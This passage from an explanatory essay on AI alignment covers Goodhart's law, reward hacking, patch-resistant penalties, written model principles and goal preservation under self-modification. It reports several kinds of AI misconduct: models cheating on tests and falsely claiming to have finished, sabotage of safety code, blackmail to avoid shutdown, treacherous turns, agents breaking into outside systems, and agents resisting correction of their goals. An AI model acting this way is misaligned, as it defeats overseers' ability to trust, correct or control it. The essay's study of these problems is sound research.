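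Errors with light tails, such as those that follow a bell curve, almost never reach extreme values. Heavy-tailed errors do so much more often, just as one earthquake can cause greater losses than years of smaller ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, more optimisation can make the true value as high as you like. If the error has a heavier tail than the true value, the proxy can rise without limit while the true value ends up no better than before training.

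Developers commonly penalise KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. This may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. The trained model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at a million, which would raise its average score by about 1,000. The penalty would be small because producing such answers slightly more often than the original model does changes overall behaviour very little.

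When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were so unlikely that using them even occasionally would have incurred a huge penalty for almost no gain. This is good evidence about those two models, but both were small, and Kwa and colleagues expect real errors not to be independent of quality.

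*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a person can safely be when using a proxy for a goal to choose among options. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a proxy with a 0.99 correlation with the goal may stop being useful once you select fewer than about the top 14% of options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the paper's formula implies that a proxy with the same correlation remains useful until you select about one option in 50 billion. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a system can safely optimise a proxy.

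In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and found that the effect of optimising a proxy does not depend only on the error's tail. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. Making the error's tail lighter causes the true value to fall faster as the proxy rises.

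They also show that when goal and error both follow a bell curve, optimising the proxy still raises the true value, as long as the goal varies more than the error. That condition matters. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5. On average, the true value then changes by

(1 − 1.5) ÷ (1 + 4 − 2 × 1.5) = −0.25

for each point the proxy gains. Optimisation does harm here without any heavy tail. A scarce resource can produce this kind of dependence, as when every extra hour of speed took an hour from care.

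### From Goodhart's law to loss of control

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, combine these results into an argument that people will lose control of general-purpose AI unless they limit how far they optimise it. The argument has five steps:

1. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's size are all finite.
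2. The objective never perfectly captures what the developers intend.
3. There is therefore always a gap between the intended goal and what the system does. Nobody can measure the tails of this gap, so harm under strong optimisation is a plausible default.
4. Nobody can tell in advance at what point the harm will begin.
5. Systems that act in the world gain from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, whatever their goals. Strong optimisation will therefore produce systems that resist correction.

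Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but they show only that a gap exists. If the proxy were never wrong by more than some amount ε, the option with the highest proxy score would be at most 2ε worse than the best option available, so a small gap would do little harm however hard the system searched. But the proxy would have to be this accurate for every option the system might consider, including those that nobody else has thought of. Developers can't show that today, but this isn't evidence that the proxy has a large error.

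Step 3 therefore moves too quickly from not knowing the tails to expecting bad ones. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against expecting bad tails, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples show that a light tail doesn't guarantee safety.

Step 4 is too strong as a general claim, because Gao and colleagues predicted where the gold reward would peak for reward models of different sizes. The step is much more plausible for goals that nobody can measure, or where the first sign of trouble might be a disaster. But it also creates a problem for the remedy Maier and colleagues suggest, because stopping early enough to leave a safety margin is hard without some idea of where the danger begins.

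The last step, from a bad outcome to a loss of control, needs a premise that Goodhart's law doesn't supply. A recommendation system could make its users miserable by maximising clicks without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off. People would lose control only if the system also made plans, understood that people might interfere and was able to stop them. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that they assume instrumental convergence for this step, and they cite philosophers who dispute it. Their argument gives a good reason for caution about optimising systems that can act in the world, but it does not show that losing control is the expected result.

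### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or training signal without doing what it was meant to measure. It is common enough in today's models for researchers to measure how often it happens. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a broader set. In the first set, the model could see the code that scored its work. In one attempt, it was asked to write a faster program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it.

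Learning to cheat on some tasks can also affect how a model behaves on others. In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of tests. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. Evidently, the rewarded actions alone did not determine what the model learned.

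*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites figures from two developers for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behavior, so they do not show which model is more honest. Because the tasks were impossible, neither figure should be read as a rate for ordinary work. But a self-improving system would often face problems that nobody has solved, and neither it nor its overseers would know in advance which were impossible.

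In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Which remedies require knowing when to stop?

Searching less hard can reduce the risk. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical options tend to avoid extremal failure. Skalse and colleagues mention a design that uses this idea, called a quantiliser. A quantiliser takes ordinary options, such as the things a competent person might do, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. If it picks from the top 10%, it is at most ten times as likely as the person to choose any particular harmful option, however badly the proxy misjudges that option.

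The designers don't need to know where the proxy starts to fail, but they must choose the fraction. A smaller fraction gives better results on the proxy but a weaker guarantee. A tenfold increase may be too much if the harm is severe enough. A quantiliser also cannot reliably find options that people would almost never think of, which are a large part of what makes a more capable system useful.

To decide when to stop training early, developers can keep some human judgements out of training and stop when the model's results on them get worse. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a first guess at the limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, so developers face the same decision when they set its size. These methods work best when the harm shows up quickly and people can undo it. If the helpline AI starts telling callers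 that their faults will clear overnight, the manager may not hear about it until the next day, after the AI has learned to do it on every call.

With a better reward model, a system can be optimised further before its true performance peaks and starts to fall. Developers can also collect fresh judgements as the system changes, so that the reward model learns about the options the system is now finding. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final reward by β*d* log *k*. They assume that the constants stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. With frequent updates, developers don't need to know as precisely where the peak is, but they still have to avoid passing it within a round, and the people giving the judgements must be able to recognise a bad answer.

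A different reply is that newer models cheat less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. The later figure of 45% for Opus 4.7 comes from a different test, so it does not show that this progress reversed. Falling rates show that developers can train much of this behavior away without knowing where any curve peaks.

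Developers have to be able to detect cheating. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If developers train a model against the same detector they use to measure cheating, the measured rate will fall whether the model cheats less or just gets better at hiding it.

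## Prohibitions and written principles

When developers catch a system cheating and forbid what it did, it may switch to another way of cheating. Suppose the helpline AI can end calls in three ways. Solving the problem closes 10 cases an hour, staying silent until the phone system hangs up closes 30, and playing hold music until the caller gives up closes 29. The manager discovers the silence and sets a penalty of 100 points for it. The penalty stops the silent calls as intended, but the AI switches to hold music because 29 is still more than 10, so callers are no better off.

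According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when a penalty rules out the highest-scoring option, the next best is often a very similar option that the penalty narrowly fails to cover.

### One penalty after another

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as certain states of people's brains. At first it has few options, so it makes people happy by organising files, telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As its programmers make it more capable, it discovers that it could use drugs instead. The example rests on the optimistic assumption that the programmers see each plan before the AI carries it out, and that they can still edit its goal.

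| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay people to give others heroin | Anyone forcing such drugs on people, with an exception for some psychiatric care |
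| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. Then it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer change its goal, and it finds a way to make people's brains produce extreme amounts of their own opiates. None of the penalties applies, because nobody is giving anybody a drug.

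The organisers of a naval wargame had a similar problem in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko, a program written by Douglas Lenat, used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swaps down, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid making the fleet less agile.

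Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal. Whatever made the banned option score well will then tend to favour options like it.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of the banned option. A designer who forbids the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check every way of affecting a brain.
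- The designers have no exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers don't need an endless list of banned moves, because the rules define a win.

Alignment researchers call a problem patch-resistant if they expect simple fixes to make it reappear elsewhere. The label is a judgement based on present knowledge, so such a problem may still have a solution. Arbital attributes the resistance in this case to how much information short phrases leave out. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" also sounds simple, but a few penalties convey only a few of the distinctions it depends on.

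### Good behavior that doesn't last

The happiness AI behaved well between penalties. Arbital's *Context disaster* is about this kind of case, in which an AI does good during development and harm after it becomes more capable. The article answers what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, that developers could test an AI in a constrained setting and release it only if it behaved well.

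Tests give a statistical guarantee only about cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. If you check a hundred apples from one barrel and they are all good, you can infer a lot about the rest of that barrel, but how much you can infer about another barrel depends on how similar the two are.

A more capable AI has more options, and one of them may be an unforeseen maximum, an option that satisfies the AI's goal best but that its programmers didn't anticipate. The AI may also have been deceiving its programmers during development, which Arbital calls a treacherous turn. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce smiles, and it understands people well enough to predict that its programmers would change this goal if it gave anyone heroin to make them smile. It will produce more smiles in the long run by behaving well until they can't interfere. Its good behavior leads the programmers to expect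 more good results, even though the AI already expects an outcome they would hate.

Longer testing can reveal unforeseen maxima if developers can safely give the AI the options it will have later. It helps much less against a treacherous turn, because the system chooses its behavior to pass the test. Arbital presents these problems as reasons not to be surprised if an AI that tests well later turns harmful. They don't show that it probably will, and some good properties may well carry over from testing.

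### Alternatives to adding penalties

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital's entry that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. He saw the argument as a good reason to reject that whole type of design. In his view, people who can't define what they want should build a system that doesn't maximise a defined quantity, such as one that takes the actions its overseers would approve of. The entry's author bet that such systems would turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details.

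Christiano's reply fits today's language models fairly well, since they don't look up the value of each option in a formula. But reinforcement learning still pushes them toward whatever scores best, and developers do add penalties, as the designers of the game-crashing AIs did. Giving up on a defined goal also leaves people with nothing exact to check the system against.

Stuart Armstrong would keep the patches but have the AI learn from their pattern. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. The robot could learn what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases, without needing a rule for every colour. With enough varied patches, it might even avoid harms that no patch mentions. But many general rules fit the same patches, including both "don't break vases" and "don't break vases while the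 owner is watching", and Armstrong worried that an AI might just learn to manipulate people.

Arbital favors an allowed list, which confines the AI to kinds of action that people have approved. An allowed list blocks options nobody has thought of, which a banned list would permit by default. This is a large advantage when the system can think of more than its designers can. However, an allowed list also blocks every good idea that nobody has approved, including many of the discoveries that make a self-improving system worth having.

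Somebody also has to decide how broad each permission is. If the helpline AI may only reset routers and read from a script, it will be unable to help many callers. If it may "talk to the caller", that permission also lets it tell them the fault will clear overnight. An approved action can also have effects the approver didn't consider, as Thompson's evolved circuits did.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how well examples of good behavior generalise. Some models acting as agents in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. To correct this, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Its rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its decision in terms of its values, the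 rate fell to about 3%.

Even a successful fix of this kind can be narrow. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This case is milder than the happiness story, since nobody found the model searching for a way round the fix, but the training still removed the behaviour developers could measure and left much of its cause.

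### Long documents instead of lists

If reasons help a model generalise, developers have a motive to write them down. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long, ordinary-language documents that describe how their models should behave.

OpenAI's written principles are in the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec combines a small set of hard rules with a larger set of defaults. Users and app developers can't override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else. Each rule has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. So it should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but a user who asks for insulting jokes about himself can override the default against abuse. The Spec also includes worked examples that show how to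 handle hard cases. In one, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without a lecture on ethics.

Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though a few absolute bans remain, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the constitution's length at more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to the company's general-access models, and some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

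Written principles for AI models combine lists of what is banned and allowed with appeals to judgement, and their writers expect to keep revising them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an August update that clarified how models should handle false premises and removed advice meant for older models.

### How the text reaches the model

A model doesn't obey a document just because its developer has published one. The best-known method of training on written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works:

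1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that are likely to produce harmful responses.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of one principle, picked at random, and the original model rewrites the answer. This happens several times with different principles.
3. The developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which one fits a principle better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the kind of answer that wins.

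The principles therefore shape the new model only through another model's reading of them.

Newer methods also teach models the text of their principles. Willison recounts that before Anthropic published the constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model might memorise a text without acting on it. They train models on documents that discuss the constitution, conversations that show it in use and stories about AIs that behave well. Documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

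No document covers every situation, and Kutasov and colleagues think a model fills the gaps with what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, which suggests that some of its good behavior was tied to the Claude character rather than to AIs in general.

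What a model has read about its principles can also determine how it handles cases its training examples didn't cover. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small model to express the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents attributing them to a liking for American things. The cheese data fitted both explanations, but the first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

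The method also worked on the blackmail-style tests. Training on documents about the spec and then on example conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included the model's reasoning, cut it only to 48% and 14%. With enough example conversations, however, this simpler method nearly matched the full one in one of the models.

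Li and colleagues then compared three specs built on the same five rules. Some models trained on the rules alone misused their own safety policies to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time, compared with 12% when the spec added many detailed rules and 2% when it instead explained the reasons for the original five. Explanations seem to help more than extra prohibitions here, but the comparison covers only one kind of misconduct in two fairly small models.

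In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely OpenAI's deployed models follow the company's Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The grader was an OpenAI model that also received a short note on what would count as compliance for each prompt, so the scores don't show that the Model Spec's text is clear on its own.

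### Contradictions and ambiguities

Even a short set of rules can have surprising results. He and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Passengers had told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

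*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far of how models handle such conflicts. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, then had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling his board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Adding versions of each request that leaned toward one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000.

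Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the spread of the scores measured how much the twelve disagreed. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies can disagree because the companies want different things, even if no document is at fault. So Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the Model Spec, against that document. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy the rules. The judges faulted all five answers for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and 9.7% of requests in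 the range where they disagreed most.

Some of these cases were real conflicts between principles. The Model Spec requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When a request has both a legitimate and a harmful use, either helping or refusing can look like a violation. In other cases the wording was too loose. Every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, and the judges passed all the refusals, although some included useful advice on self-defence and others offered nothing.

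The judges also often disagreed with each other, with each pair reaching the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a model wrote a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 accepted the course because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as breaking the rule on accuracy because it left out established science.

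The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one answer usually passed, and when all five failed, a sixth might have satisfied the rules. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, add that models may disagree because of their training, and that this method misses any contradiction that all the models resolve in the same way.

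Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text of the Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model look for pairs that no answer could satisfy together. To report a contradiction, the language model had to describe a specific situation and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only code. The model should leave everything else unchanged under one rule, but return code that runs under another. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the findings.

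Five contradictions in 405 rules is not many, though the search could have missed others. Ambiguity seems to be more common. He et al. used five open models to judge whether real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, the five judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. That share was over 85% for the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

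The models usually disagreed less when He and colleagues told them how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes adding decided cases from different cultures, much as courts use precedents to work out what a word like "just" requires. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between models from different companies to find unclear passages, because models from the same family may share a misreading. The same risk applies when a self-improving system checks its successor's reading of a rule against its own. Agreement makes behavior more predictable, but models can still agree on a reading that nobody intended.

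### Have language models solved specification?

It is surprising that this approach works at all. In an essay written before modern language models, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie for your mother to be far away from a burning building. The genie throws her out of it, because you didn't specify that you wanted her alive and unhurt. Current models don't need to be told this when you ask how to get her out.

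Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, described a "value identification problem": how to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. They expected this to be hard because human values are complex. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should change people's minds about alignment, because it could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and would state its judgement when asked. He argued that developers could soon use a model's answers as the function MIRI had described.

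MIRI's reply, as Barnett summarises it, is that understanding was never the main difficulty. A capable AI would learn what people value but might not pursue it. Similarly, people understand that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Barnett agrees that an AI could understand human values without caring about them, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He argues that MIRI used to present both understanding and caring as hard problems, and that understanding now looks much easier. The old talks and papers he quotes support his account of MIRI's earlier position. MIRI's Rob Bensinger also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to understand language so well so early.

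Whether the easier problem is solved depends on what people use the answer for. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand moral judgement better than a human's, which seems right for a model that gives advice or reviews an ordinary plan. But if a system searches for whatever the function rates highest, the function has to be accurate on options that no person has judged, and Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that it will be. OpenAI also points out that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values.

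Anthropic's experiments show that a model can give good ethical advice without acting on it, and that training on such advice can improve its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write conversations in which an AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The same model had misbehaved in 22% of tests that placed it in a dilemma of its own. Training it on a small set of these conversations cut that rate to about 1%, even though the AI in them only ever advised someone else.

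Most of that improvement came from having Claude compare each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Where the constitution is vague, the rewriting model's interpretation of it goes into the training of the next model.

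## Whether a goal survives self-modification

If each model helps to train the next, a misreading in one round could change the goals of every later model. But a system that plans ahead has a reason to prevent this. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to keep its utility function, and so its goal, unchanged. The system chooses modifications by its present goal, and a successor with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the present one. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is an agent that loves books, which would reject a change that gave it the goal of burning them, however well the new version might achieve that goal.

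Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that a self-modifying agent will try to preserve its goals. A strange goal might refer to itself, as when an agent's utility depends on what its own memory holds. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. An agent with rivals might add a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and show them its new code to deter attacks. This last change serves the old goal, but people would still have to deal with a vengeful system.

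The argument for goal preservation shows only what an agent would try to do. In Salib's example, a clip-making AI has every reason to pass on its goal but can't, because nobody knows how to read that goal in its weights.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that Omohundro's argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In the paper's example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 on each turn. It discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

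Suppose that playing well earns 0.6 a turn, and that after the change the AI would stop trying and earn nothing by the old measure. If each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before, a steady income of *r* per turn is worth *r*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*r*. Whether the AI types the command depends on which goal it uses to score the future and whose behaviour it expects.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future actions from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
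|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either version | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | its modified self | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent types the command and then has no reason to play chess. At worst, it works only to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent doesn't account for how a modification will change its behavior, so it is indifferent to modification and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone.

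In symbols, the realistic agent values an action *a* that installs a new policy π′ at

*Q*(*a*) = E[*u*(what happens next) + γ*V*(the future under π′)],

where γ is the discount (0.9 here) and both *u* and *V* use the present utility function. The hedonistic agent uses the new utility function instead, and the ignorant agent replaces π′ with its present policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts by choosing optimally, every later version will do as well, judged by the original utility function, as the original agent would have. The agent can still make useful changes, such as running faster. Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only for a definite gain. The newer theorem also covers cases where modifying and not modifying are equally good.

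The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification will do and always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents that sometimes pick a worse action, because the damage can compound with each modification. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess player might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

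Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. It would resist designers who tried to correct the goal. If they had built it to keep learning what they want, it might switch the learning off. "Safe" here therefore means only that the agent keeps its original goal, even if that goal is mistaken.

### Rewriting only with a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a system that changes itself only when it has proved the change beneficial. It starts with axioms that describe its own code, its surroundings and its utility function. While one part of the program works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that some rewrite would raise expected utility. When the search finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The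 machine adopts a new utility function only if it proves that the switch would raise expected utility as measured by the current one, so it is a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' terms.

Useful proofs of improvement are very hard to find. Even a tool for running tests may not improve a coding agent, because it may confuse the agent's language model, depending on how that model was trained. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) also proves that any system that relies on such proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. Showing that a new program is better may require showing that the old one would never have succeeded, however long it ran, and no fixed proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

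### The Löbian obstacle

A more basic difficulty arises when the successor will also act on proofs. By Vinge's principle, the parent can't work out in advance everything a more capable successor will do, so it has to approve the successor's way of reasoning in general. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the argument the parent would ideally make: my reasoning is sound, and the successor reasons similarly, so its reasoning is sound too.

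Call the shared proof system *T*. For the parent to trust the successor about a statement *P*, it must prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that *T* can prove this only if it can already prove *P*. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Kurt Gödel had shown how to build such sentences.
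2. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together, *T* proves *P*.
3. *T* can follow step 2 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
4. Now suppose that *T* also proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". With step 3, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
5. But that is *L*. So *T* has proved *L* and, by step 2, it proves *P*.

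A parent that trusted its successor about the safety of every button could prove that every button is safe to press, including one that sets off a bomb. If it trusted the successor about every statement, it could prove that 0 = 1.

The parent can still accept any proof it has checked. It could therefore check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts, but then the successor could never act faster than the parent could check its proofs.

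Another option is for an agent to trust only successors that use a weaker proof system. In a sequence of systems starting with *T*₀, each later system adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₅₀ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₄₉. After 50 successions, the agent uses *T*₀, and the sequence has no weaker system for its successor to use. Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays this. Logicians can define a system above all the numbered ones, but an agent using it must still choose a numbered system for its successor, so the successions still end after a finite number of steps.

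Each step down to a weaker system also reduces what an agent can prove. In a puzzle called the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that keeps growing new ones, and every way of cutting eventually kills it. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all hydras at once. Adding the assumption that everything arithmetic proves is true is enough to prove the general case. A line of agents with ever weaker systems would lose results like this instead of improving.

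### How much trust can a parent recover?

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for "tiling agents", which could keep approving successors like themselves. According to Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

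In one construction, each system trusts the next only if the number of the current step, *n*, does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The system can check this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, which blocks the argument that would otherwise lead to a contradiction. The drawback is that a powerful system built this way comes to hold the odd belief that set theory does contain a contradiction.

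The other construction uses a number *k* whose value the agent doesn't know. If *k* is greater than zero and the successor proves that an action will do no harm for *k* steps, the parent may rely on that proof for *k* − 1 steps. Someone outside the system can see that *k* can be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can be arbitrarily long, but the agent never learns that its trust won't run out.

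Other proposals change the logic. Weaver's own proposal might amount to limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard models of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring certainty, and improves them as it computes for longer. The probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. In the long run, if the algorithm learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 90%, it would already give the statement roughly that probability. This recovers much of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out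 for proofs. However, the trust is approximate, it applies to the same algorithm after more computation rather than to a redesigned successor, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the obstacle may look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical systems will have to reason with uncertainty, but they answer that similar obstacles appeared in early probabilistic logics. Still, the theorem limits what a parent can prove about its successor and doesn't suggest that the successor is unsafe. People do mathematics without a proof that it is consistent. A system that settled for very high confidence rather than proof could go ahead too, but it would accept a small risk of error in every round of self-modification.

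### Testing instead of proving

Today's self-improving systems accept that risk. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. Their system is a coding agent made of Python code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
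2. The parent reads the records of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

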